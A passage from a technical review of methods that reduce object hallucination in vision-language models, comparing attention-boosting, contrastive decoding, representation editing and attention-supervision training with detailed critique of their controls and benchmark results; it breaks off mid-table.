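If the model neglects the image, a more direct response is to increase its attention to the image tokens. An existing method, PAI, boosts all of them. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, object that this also strengthens irrelevant regions. Their method, called CAI, proceeds as follows for each new word:

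1. At the lowest layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current text token and each image token i, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a weight w_i between 0 and 1.
2. In later layers, it reads the model's provisional prediction with the logit lens and measures its entropy, which is high when the model is uncertain.
3. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it raises the attention score A_i of each image token before the softmax:

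A_i ← A_i + |A_i| w_i

For LLaVA-1.5, CAI reduced CHAIR_s from 56.6% to 43.6% and raised the average POPE score from 74.8% to 77.1%. PAI, which boosts every image token, gave 54.8% and 74.6%. CAI's gains are large given that it added only about 3% to the time per token, and they don't involve the plausibility constraint.

However, choosing the right region probably doesn't explain these results. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid can only produce weights between 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose a patch with the object has a similarity of 0.3, a patch of wall has 0, and both have an attention score of 2. The new scores are 3.15 and 3.00. Relative to a text token with an unchanged score, the object patch's attention weight grows about 3.2-fold and the wall patch's about 2.7-fold, so most of the change is a boost to the whole image. CAI's advantage over PAI could come mainly from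 the strength of the boost or from applying it only at uncertain words. Setting every w_i to 0.5, or shuffling the w_i between patches, would test this.

The main results also lack a comparison with greedy decoding. Lei and colleagues label the baseline only "Regular", and its CHAIR_s of 56.6% is closer to the 57.4% that Bendre and colleagues found for sampling than to their 50.0% for greedy decoding. CAI's 43.6% is lower than both of Bendre and colleagues' scores, but Lei and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens instead of 1,024, which can lower CHAIR by itself. They don't report recall with these scores, so it is unclear whether CAI's captions also mention fewer real objects.

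Lei and colleagues describe contrastive decoding as an optional addition to CAI. On captions, attention accounted for 13 of the 17 points of improvement. On POPE, it accounted for only 2.3 of 8.9 points, and the other 6.6 appeared when they added contrastive decoding. Given the evidence on "yes" answers, those 6.6 points need the same test with a constant. CAI also can't help when the model is confident in a hallucination. In one example, the model mentioned a plane that wasn't there, but its uncertainty was too low to trigger the method.

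*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves the subtraction into the attention layers. Its method, attention contrastive decoding (ACD), compares each token's attention weight in the normal run, a, with its weight in the second run, a′. If a′ is greater than a, the new weight is (1 + α)a − αa′; otherwise, it is (1 + α)a. With α = 1, a token whose weight drops from 0.10 to 0.04 under noise gets a new weight of 0.20, while one whose weight rises from 0.05 to 0.08 gets 0.02.

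ACD avoids some damage that subtracting logits can cause. With Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD produced malformed output, such as endless loops of non-English text, for 12.8% of POPE questions and 69.2% of questions on MME, another yes-or-no benchmark, while ACD produced none. Compared with regular decoding, ACD also lowered the model's CHAIR_s from 23.2% to 20.8% and raised recall from 47.2% to 49.1%, so the improvement didn't come from mentioning fewer real objects.

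These experiments used sampling by default. *Beyond Logits* also tests greedy decoding, where LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s was 51.6% without ACD and 50.5% with it. But the figures without ACD appear to be for VCD, because the one for sampling is identical to the VCD result elsewhere in the paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show an advantage over plain greedy decoding, for which Bendre and colleagues measured 50.0% on their own set of photographs.

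It would also be informative to compare ACD with a control that selects tokens at random and gives them the same total weight. The new attention weights in ACD's formula always add up to more than 1, so ACD amplifies the output of the attention heads even if it picks the wrong tokens. The ablations show that adjusting tokens selectively works better than subtracting uniformly (CHAIR_s of 51.0% against 52.1%), but they don't include this random control.

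*BOS Summary* takes another approach to attention drift. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token in the sequence, but that token normally can't attend to anything after it. The method lets the first token attend to the whole image and question at one layer, so later tokens can get information about both from it. Compared with direct prompting, the method changed POPE accuracy by +1.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, +0.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, −1.2 for Gemma 3 4B and +0.2 for Gemma 3 12B. Zhu and colleagues report larger gains on reasoning questions, but the POPE results give little reason to use the method against hallucinated objects.

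### Erasing an object from the image tokens

Contrastive decoding and attention shifts don't require knowing which object the model has hallucinated. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, first try to identify it with the logit lens. They apply the lens to every image token at every layer, and take the highest probability that any of them gives to the object's name:

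c_o = max over layers ℓ and image tokens i of p_ℓi(object)

In captions of 5,000 photographs, this internal confidence was higher for objects that were present than for absent ones. A low value therefore suggests that a mentioned object is a hallucination. The editing method, ProjectAway, then does the following:

1. It runs the object's name through the language model and stores the state t of its last token at a chosen layer.
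2. At a chosen layer, it computes the product k · t for the state k of each image token.
3. If the product is positive, it subtracts the part of k that lies along t:

k ← k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t

4. The model writes a new caption from the edited image tokens.

If k = (3, 4) and t = (2, 0), then k · t = 6 and ‖t‖² = 4. With α = 1, the edit gives (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4), which has no component along t. The researchers found that stronger edits worked best, with α = 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5. In the example, α = 3.5 gives (−7.5, 4). With α above 1, the edit pushes the image token in the direction opposite to t, which makes it closer to steering than to erasing the object.

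The following results are for erasing either all the hallucinated objects in a caption at once or all the real ones. The researchers used human annotations to tell them apart.

| Model | Objects erased | Disappeared from the caption | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | none | – | 15.0% | 54.1% |
| InstructBLIP | hallucinated | 74.3% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| InstructBLIP | real | 15.0% | 17.3% | 58.3% |
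| LLaVA-1.5 | none | – | 14.6% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | hallucinated | 72.8% | 11.2% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | real | 8.3% | 15.2% | 52.4% |

Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they are represented more weakly in the image tokens. Another possible explanation is that the model was less certain about the words for these objects, so almost any disturbance could replace them. The edits to real objects are a useful control because they also disturbed the image tokens. They didn't make hallucinations rarer, so the direction of the edit mattered. Erasing the direction of an unrelated object that the caption doesn't mention would be a cleaner control.

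The large reductions in the table depend on annotations that a developer wouldn't have for new images. Using the model's internal confidence to choose which objects to erase reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7%, which is the more realistic figure. Unlike VCD's gains, this reduction depends on an explanation method, because the logit lens determines which objects to target.

Editing the image tokens may not be necessary. Once the logit lens has flagged "chair" as a likely hallucination, a developer could forbid the word and have the model write the caption again. This would be a simple baseline for ProjectAway, since both methods would use the same information about which objects to remove. If it worked as well as ProjectAway, the benefit would come from detecting the hallucination, not from editing the image tokens.

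## Training on human attention maps, and the test with random ones

A developer who thinks a model relies on the wrong part of an image can also retrain it with an added loss that pulls its heat map towards the regions people consider relevant. Two 2019 methods that did this gained 7 to 10 points on a test designed to stop models from guessing answers from the question alone. In 2020, other researchers obtained the same gains using random regions instead. Their experiment is still a good test of such methods, including the attention supervision methods of 2025 and 2026.

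### A test that punishes guessing

In an ordinary benchmark, the same answers are common in the training and test questions. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" whenever a question begins with "What sport" will often be right without using the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by dividing an existing benchmark differently. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as "What color is the" and "white", and put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Nearly all the words in the test questions still appear in training.

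The result is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In its first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The second version, which the later studies used, reorganises the benchmark VQAv2. A model that received only the question scored 43.0% on VQAv2 and 16.0% on VQA-CP. MCB, which won a 2016 competition in visual question answering, dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%.

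### How HINT and SCR work

Both 2019 methods used UpDn, an older kind of VLM. An object detector finds 36 regions in the image and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. UpDn combines these vectors with the question and scores a fixed list of answers. The heat of region i for answer a is its sensitivity:

S(a, i) = Σ_c ∂P(a)/∂v_ic

Here v_ic is the c-th number in the region's vector, and P(a) is the model's score for the answer. The sensitivity is high if a small increase in all these numbers would raise the score. Positive and negative gradients can cancel, so a region may have a sensitivity near zero even if changing it would strongly affect the answer.

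*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses human data from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer a question. The sharpened parts form attention maps, which cover about 6% of the questions in the benchmark. HINT gives each region a human score between 0 and 1, which is higher when more of the attention falls inside the region relative to outside it. It then compares every pair of regions. If the model's output for the correct answer is more sensitive to the region with the lower human score, HINT adds the difference between the two sensitivities to the ordinary loss for answering correctly.

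For the green banana, suppose the human scores are 0.9 for the fruit, 0.3 for the table and 0.1 for the window, and the model's sensitivities for "green" are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The fruit should rank above the table and the window but ranks below both, so the loss is (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4. The table and window are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the loss.

HINT, which applies a ranking loss to the model's gradients, raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to the model's attention weights did not help (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers may not use the regions that attention selects, whereas a loss on gradients affects every layer. Gradients also correlated better than attention with an occlusion test of which regions mattered (rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.10).

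Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that a wrong answer can also depend on the right region. Their method, SCR, needs only a set of probably relevant regions, not a full ranking. It adds two losses:

- The influence-strengthening loss applies when regions outside the set have a higher sensitivity for the correct answer than the best region inside it.
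- The self-critical loss considers up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one. It penalises them for being more sensitive to that best region than the correct answer is, with a smaller penalty for wrong answers close in meaning to the correct one.

If "yellow" scores higher than "green" and has a sensitivity of 0.3 to the fruit, against 0.1 for "green", the self-critical loss lowers the sensitivity of "yellow" and raises that of "green". SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when the relevant regions came from people's written explanations, and 48.5% when they came from matching objects named in the question or answer. Human explanations thus accounted for only about 1 of the 10 points gained, although the automatically chosen regions included more than half of those that the human explanations identified.

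### The experiment with random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reran both methods with deliberately unhelpful regions. For "irrelevant" regions, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the fruit would get 0.1 and the window 0.9. For random regions, they drew every score at random, either once for all of training or again in each pass through the data. The following results are averages over five runs.

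| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQAv2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no change | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
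| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Penalty without regions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

HINT gained 8.1 points on VQA-CP with human regions and 8.0 with random ones. The human maps therefore added almost nothing to HINT's score and nothing to SCR's.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra losses kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in VQA-CP's training questions but a less common one in its test questions, so any disturbance that makes the model less likely to answer "no" will raise its test score. The results by question type fit this explanation. HINT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human regions and to 66.9% with fixed random regions. Its accuracy on counting questions, which depend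 heavily on finding the right objects, rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with either kind of region. Accuracy on the remaining questions hardly changed.

To test the explanation, the researchers designed a penalty that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one, while the ordinary loss continues to reward correct answers. The penalty uses neither regions nor gradients with respect to the image. It is strongest for answers the model already favours, which probably weakens the model's tendency to answer "no". Applying the penalty to 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%, higher than HINT achieved with human maps.

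The other two columns of the table also support this account. HINT lost about 10 points on VQA-CP's training questions and 3 on VQAv2, where the answer frequencies stay the same. A model that had learned to use the image better should do well on both. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on VQAv2, but they fine-tuned on the entire training set, not just the questions with human maps. Fine-tuning on a small part of the data can make a model forget some of the rest, so these losses are weaker evidence than the result with random regions.

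The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same questions with only the ordinary loss. Such fine-tuning alone probably wouldn't have produced the gain, because Selvaraju and colleagues used the same training data in their unsuccessful experiment with attention weights.

HINT's sensitivities did agree slightly better with human attention after training on human regions (a correlation of 0.10) than after training on fixed random ones (0.05). But even then, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant for only 29.76% of its correct answers. For SCR, the figure was 19.78%. Training on human regions also somewhat changed which questions the models got right, though not how many. In HINT, the two versions trained on random regions were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of the test questions, while each agreed with the version trained on human regions on only 91% to 92%.

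*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes VQA-CP as an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Researchers had designed almost all the published methods to score well on this test set. Weakening one habit could improve VQA-CP scores without improving grounding, much as a constant push towards "yes" could improve POPE scores without reducing hallucination.

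### Better objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept that HINT and SCR made little use of human regions, but argue that a better training objective can. Besides the ordinary loss, VisFIS has four parts:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it receives only the relevant regions.
- **Uncertainty:** it should give all answers similar probabilities when it receives only irrelevant regions.
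- **Invariance:** the heat map should give irrelevant regions values near zero.
- **Alignment:** the whole heat map should resemble the human one.

The first two parts train the model's answers directly, so the model can't satisfy them just by producing a more human-looking heat map. The researchers tested UpDn on questions whose answer frequencies matched those in training ("same") and on questions whose answer frequencies differed ("shifted"). CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly, while GQA uses photographs.

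| Training | CLEVR-XAI, same | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, same | GQA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| Hiding random regions, newly chosen each time | 71.7% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 31.7% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% | 51.4% | 32.0% |
| SCR | 71.5% | 37.3% | 51.5% | 31.6% |
| VisFIS, human regions | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% |

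These results address two of the objections to HINT and SCR. VisFIS worked only with correct regions, and it improved accuracy even when the answer frequencies were the same in training and test, an improvement that forgetting the language prior would not explain. On questions about photographs with human attention maps, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 38.8% with the same frequencies and from 28.8% to 31.2% with shifted ones.

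However, the random control exaggerates the benefit, because it did worse than unmodified training. The control hides the same randomly chosen regions of a picture throughout training, so the model may be asked about an object that is always hidden. Hiding new random regions each time is a fairer comparison. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, this alone gained 2.3 points, so about 4.7 points of VisFIS's 7.0-point gain depended on the rest of the method.

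Ying and colleagues also replaced the human regions with random ones in one part of the method at a time. Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the random regions were used for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. It was 44.2% when they were used for invariance, so that part did not need correct regions. In LXMERT, a stronger model that starts from pretrained weights, the whole method raised accuracy on these questions by only 1.1 points (73.8% to 74.8%).

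The improvement doesn't seem to come from heat maps looking more human. The correlation between UpDn's heat maps and the human ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23 under VisFIS, when measured with a more faithful method than the one used in training. For individual answers, agreement with the human map was associated with accuracy only if the heat map was faithful. Among the most faithful maps, answers were right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful maps, accuracy was almost the same whatever the level of agreement.

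Measures of grounding also did not help predict which models would do well on shifted questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions alone predicted this with a correlation of 0.863, and adding three measures of whether a model used the right regions gave 0.852. A developer therefore still has to test the model on shifted questions.

### Better tests

In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) criticize the tests. They argue that a correct answer should require both using the relevant part of the image and reasoning correctly about it. Better grounding may then fail to raise accuracy because the reasoning is still wrong. Accuracy can also rise without better grounding if the test allows shortcuts, and VQA-CP allows many. They altered parts of the input to see what UpDn's answers depended on, and found that about 72% of its correct answers on VQA-CP were poorly grounded.

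Their own test, GQA-AUG, changes the image but not the question. UpDn receives each image as a list of detected objects, with word vectors for their names and attributes. If the answer to a question is "cat", the test replaces the cat in that list with a dog, a bird or another animal, which changes the correct answer. UpDn scored 40.1% with the original images and 16.3% with the altered ones. Only 3.7% of its answers on the altered images were correct but poorly grounded, so a model is much less likely to succeed by guessing on this test.

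A training method called Infusion then raised accuracy on the altered questions to 64.4%. Object detectors often misname things, so Infusion corrects the names and attributes of the relevant objects in the training data. This gives the model a more reliable link between those objects and the answers. Infusion doesn't change how often each answer occurs in training, so the gain can't come from changing those frequencies.

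Higher scores on GQA-AUG depend at least partly on grounding, but the study did not test HINT or SCR on it, so the results don't support either method. Infusion uses annotations of the relevant objects but no heat map. Its large gain may also depend on how closely its corrected training data resemble the altered test images, where the objects that determine the answer are always named correctly. On the original questions, which still contained the detector's mistakes, accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%. Correcting the same number of irrelevant objects would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing which objects matter.

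### Guiding a classifier with a sentence

Human attention maps are expensive, but CLIP can produce a substitute from a short description. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used this to train an ordinary image classifier on Waterbirds, where the background is a known spurious cue. Their method, GALS, first computes Grad-CAM maps from CLIP for "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird" and averages them. During training, it adds the loss

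λ Σ_p |∂y/∂x_p| (1 − A_p)

where x_p is a pixel, y is the classifier's output and A_p is the heat at that pixel, between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the output is sensitive to pixels outside the bird.

The researchers trained on the usual Waterbirds images, where 95% of the backgrounds match the type of bird, and on a harder version where all of them do. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

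| Training | 95% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| More weight for the rarer class | 73.7% | 34.8% |
| Attention learned without guidance | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

The gain was much larger when every background matched its bird. The training labels then fit both recognising birds and recognising backgrounds, and the heat map shows which is intended. Training with heat maps also changed what the classifier relied on. On the harder version, the hottest point of a separately computed heat map fell on the bird in 59.3% of images, up from 46.5%.

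Petryk and colleagues did not try random maps, so part of the gain could come from regularisation. Their second experiment makes it unlikely that all of it does. They kept the training images but changed the descriptions to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" and tested the classifier on recognising backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%, so the same kind of loss could favour either the bird or the background, depending on the map. Testing each guided classifier on both tasks would have made the comparison more direct.

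GALS requires a description of the task but not of the spurious cue. But the validation and test images showed each type of bird equally often on land and water, and building such a set requires knowing that the background is a problem. The method also fails when CLIP's heat map misses the object. The cue must also occupy different pixels from the object. If a classifier uses race to predict age, for example, a map of the face can't separate the two.

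## Rewarding current models for attending to the right region

Researchers have revived attention supervision for generative VLMs by adding a loss during fine-tuning or a reward during reinforcement learning. The target regions come from boxes drawn by people, object detectors, the model's own reasoning, or tests that alter parts of the image.

Attention supervision can be used to improve a model's answers, which benchmarks measure, or to make its heat maps more faithful explanations. Most studies measure the quality of a map by its overlap with boxes around the relevant objects. Training a map to match boxes will usually raise this overlap, whether or not the answers depend on the highlighted regions. A study therefore needs an intervention, such as masking those regions, to show that its explanations improved. To claim that the regions improved the answers, it needs to compare against training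 on random regions, a control that HINT failed.

### A loss on attention weights

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, introduced KLAL, a loss that compares the model's attention with a target map. For each layer l, the software takes the attention from the last answer token to the image tokens, rescales it to sum to 1 and averages it over the heads. This gives a distribution Q_l, which the loss compares with the target distribution P:

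loss = (ordinary text loss) + λ · (1/L) Σ_l Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_li)

L is the number of layers, and the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose an image has four tokens and the target is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Evenly spread attention gives a divergence of 0.45, while attention of (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) gives 0.04. Because of the rescaling, the loss controls how attention is spread over the image, but not how attention is divided between the image and the text. In the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image got only 2.3% of the last answer token's attention on average.

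The targets required no new annotation. When the task was to count how often two lines cross, the targets were the patches containing the crossings. When the task was to decide whether a line connects two nodes, they were the patches along that line. For photographs, the researchers used existing points or boxes. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Task | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KLAL |
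|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| Tracing connections | 49.6% | 53.8% | 62.2% |
| Locating a coloured grid cell | 6.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |
| Pointing to objects in photographs | 16.8% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.1% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

KLAL clearly improved the answers on the first four tasks. HINT's gains probably came from weakening a habit of guessing, but that is a poor explanation here because guessed coordinates are almost never right. However, KLAL's target maps contain part of the solution. A picture with four crossings has four bright spots in its target map, whereas plain fine-tuning provides only the number 4. Training the model to write out the coordinates of the crossings would show whether the gain comes from supervising attention or from the extra labels. The study also has no control with wrong target maps.

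The attention maps also moved towards the targets. In the crossing task, the original model gave the average target token less attention than the average image token, and plain fine-tuning didn't change this. Only KLAL raised the target tokens' attention above the image average. The researchers didn't mask the crossings to test whether the answers had become more dependent on them.

### Training image tokens to name what they show

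Another approach supervises the image tokens themselves. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, apply the logit lens to each image token at the last layer and read the probability p_i(w) of an object's name w. Their Logit Lens Loss raises this probability inside the object's box B and lowers it in the rest of the image, R:

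loss = (1/|B|) Σ_{i in B} −log p_i(w) + (1/|R|) Σ_{i in R} −log(1 − p_i(w))

A banana token that gives "banana" a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the first sum, and a table token that gives "banana" a probability of 0.1 contributes about 0.11 to the second. The boxes came from existing datasets such as RefCOCO, in which people describe an object in a photograph.

The new loss improved the maps greatly. The researchers turned each map into an outline by keeping only the areas brighter than its average, then compared it with the object's true outline. On RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO with longer descriptions, the overlap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 53.2% originally, 54.5% after plain fine-tuning and 65.9% with the new loss.

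These maps locate objects better, but they are not necessarily more faithful. No later layer reads the final states of the image tokens, so those states can't affect the answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki themselves derive that, for the same reason, ordinary training sends no gradient to these states. The loss can improve answers only by changing weights that also affect earlier layers or the text tokens.

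The answers improved somewhat. On general questions from VQAv2 and GQA, the loss added only 0.1 to 0.3 points over plain fine-tuning. When the training questions resembled the test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on POPE's popular setting rose from 86.8% to 90.5% with plain fine-tuning and to 93.9% with the loss, but only the loss used object boxes. In a fairer comparison, both versions trained on RefCOCO, and plain fine-tuning also used the boxes by learning to write their coordinates. The model then scored 86.3% with plain fine-tuning and 87.9% with the loss, a gain of 1.6 points that is still worthwhile.

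*Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the probabilities with angles. They argue that the softmax makes related words compete, so raising "cat" can lower "kitten", and that a few image tokens with very long vectors dominate the maps. The new map uses the cosine similarity between an image token's final state and the word's output vector, which doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Training with it raised overlap on object categories outside the training data from 33.5% to 51.6%. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it also raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.2% on VQAv2 and from 87.5% to 89.9% on POPE.

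In this study's intervention, replacing the patches that the angular map ranked highest with an average patch lowered accuracy at finding described objects from 91.8% to 77.4%, while replacing the same number of random patches lowered it to 87.6%. So the map highlights patches that matter for this task. But because the task is to locate an object, any map that highlights the object would probably pass this test.

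### Rewarding answers that draw on a marked region

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and then makes the better ones more likely. Several of these methods use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage from its reward r:

advantage = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image.

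Saliency-R1, a method that Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, introduced, adds a reward for the heat map. The map starts from the direct contribution of each image token to the logit of an answer word, in a sum over layers and attention heads much like the one Gandelsman and colleagues used for CLIP. It then follows the path through the model's written reasoning. If a word in the reasoning puts 0.3 of its attention on a patch, and the answer puts 0.5 of its attention on that word, this path gets a weight of 0.15. With H_i for the resulting positive heat at position i, the reward is

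r_saliency = Σ_{i in box} H_i / Σ_i H_i

The full reward is the share of heat inside the box, plus up to 1 point for correctness and 1 for the required format. A correct, well-formatted answer with 60% of its heat in the box earns 2.6, and one with 20% earns 2.2. The boxes came from 8,080 examples in Visual-CoT, a dataset that marks the regions relevant to each question.

On held-out examples, the share of heat inside the box was 19.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25.3% after similar training without the saliency reward, and 30.1% with it. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require the reward. The remaining gain shows that the maps agree better with the boxes, but training had optimised nearly the same quantity. Gong and colleagues tested the map's faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels, and it matched or beat most other methods, but they ran this test on the 3-billion-parameter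 model without this training. Training against a map could make it less faithful, so the trained model needs the test as well.

Adding the saliency reward to reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. A model trained with the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, scored only 0.6 points below one trained with the full method. The researchers suggest that a model which attends to the right region tends to answer correctly. Rewarding attention to random boxes would test this explanation by showing how much of the gain comes from rewarding attention to any region, right or wrong.

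EASE, from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, has that control. Its pipeline extracts phrases relevant to the correct answer and uses grounding models, which find described objects in images, to draw boxes around them. Each of the K boxes becomes a smooth spot G_k that is brightest in the centre, and a tenth of the target spreads evenly over all N image tokens:

P_i = 0.9 · (1/K) Σ_k G_k(i) + 0.1 / N

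EASE adds the loss Σ_i Q_i log(Q_i / P_i) for up to 64 tokens of each response, where Q is the attention to the image at a layer two-thirds of the way through the language model and P is the target distribution. This loss mainly penalizes attention outside the target region, whereas KLAL's version of the divergence mainly penalizes too little attention inside it. EASE applies the loss only to correct answers. Applying it to incorrect answers as well lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.8% to 78.4%.

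Across 11 benchmarks and three models, EASE scored 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. In the test with wrong regions, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 79.6% on three benchmarks with DAPO and 81.8% with EASE, but 76.2% when EASE's boxes were placed at random and 76.3% when they were moved away from the evidence. Small errors in half of the boxes lowered the average by only 0.6 points. EASE therefore needs roughly correct regions, unlike HINT. Correct boxes added 2.2 points over DAPO, and the rest of the 5.6-point gap between correct and random boxes comes from the harm done by random ones.

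EASE also has the best evidence of a change in what the model uses. Hu and colleagues masked the evidence region in 1,000 held-out examples and, as a control, masked an area of the same size and shape elsewhere.

| Training | Original image | Evidence masked | Other area masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 79.0% | 19.6% | 73.4% |
| EASE | 82.3% | 10.9% | 76.1% |

Both models depended heavily on the evidence, EASE more than DAPO. Cutting attention to the evidence at the supervised layer had a much smaller effect. It lowered EASE's accuracy to 74.4%, compared with 80.5% when the same amount of attention to other tokens was cut. For DAPO, the figures were 74.8% and 77.6%. EASE made the supervised attention more relevant to the answer, but most of the information still reached the answer by other routes, so a heat map of that layer would be an incomplete explanation.

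### Self-Saliency on 25 benchmarks

Saliency-R1 and EASE both decide in advance where the model should look. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, object that another line of reasoning might lead to the same correct answer from different regions. Their method, Self-Saliency, takes the target from the model's own text:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and a small classifier picks out the steps that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left".
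2. Grounding-DINO, an object detector that accepts text, draws boxes around the things each step mentions.
3. The software averages the attention from the words of that step to each image patch, using two selected heads.
4. It scores the step by the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention anywhere in the image:

φ = (average attention in the boxes) / (highest attention in the image)

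The saliency reward is the average φ over these steps. It has a weight of 0.4, alongside rewards for correctness and format. The researchers chose the two heads, both in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, because their scores correlated most strongly with accuracy on Visual-CoT. The finished model runs without the classifier or the detector.

The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples of visual reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to the 8,080 Saliency-R1 examples, holding out 100 for validation. To avoid choosing favourable tests, they evaluated on 25 benchmarks used in recent work. They also retrained earlier methods from the same starting point and ran two controls with different boxes.

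| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 |
| Initial fine-tuning | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without a saliency reward | 63.5 |
| Saliency reward for a fixed central rectangle | 63.4 |
| Saliency reward for objects in the question | 63.3 |
| Saliency-R1 | 63.6 |
| EASE | 62.9 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

Self-Saliency did best, but only about a quarter of its 3.1-point gain over the original model came from the saliency reward. Initial fine-tuning added about 1.6 points and ordinary reinforcement learning another 0.8. Rewarding attention to the central rectangle or to objects mentioned in the question added nothing, so the last 0.8 points depended on the boxes from the model's reasoning.

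That last gain is also uncertain. The standard errors for the individual benchmarks imply an error of about 0.3 points for each mean. This includes only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The researchers don't report repeated training runs, which could differ by as much as the methods do. They also tuned the weight of their own reward but kept Saliency-R1's published weight.

On this broader set of tests, Saliency-R1's advantage over the same training without a saliency reward shrank to 0.1 points. Hu and colleagues hadn't released their annotations for EASE, so the comparison used the Saliency-R1 boxes instead, which makes EASE's result harder to interpret. In a separate check with EASE's own software, EASE beat DAPO by 2.5 points on benchmarks of natural images, close to the original claim. But DAPO had scored slightly below the model it started from, so part of EASE's advantage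 came from avoiding that drop.

### Where Self-Saliency made answers worse

The average doesn't show that Self-Saliency scored lower than both the original model and reinforcement learning without the saliency reward on many of the 25 benchmarks, nine in each comparison. Six benchmarks fell in both comparisons, and the table shows all 12 that fell in at least one.

| Benchmark | Original | Without saliency reward | Self-Saliency |
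|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| DailyClue | 35.4 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| HallusionBench | 63.2 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
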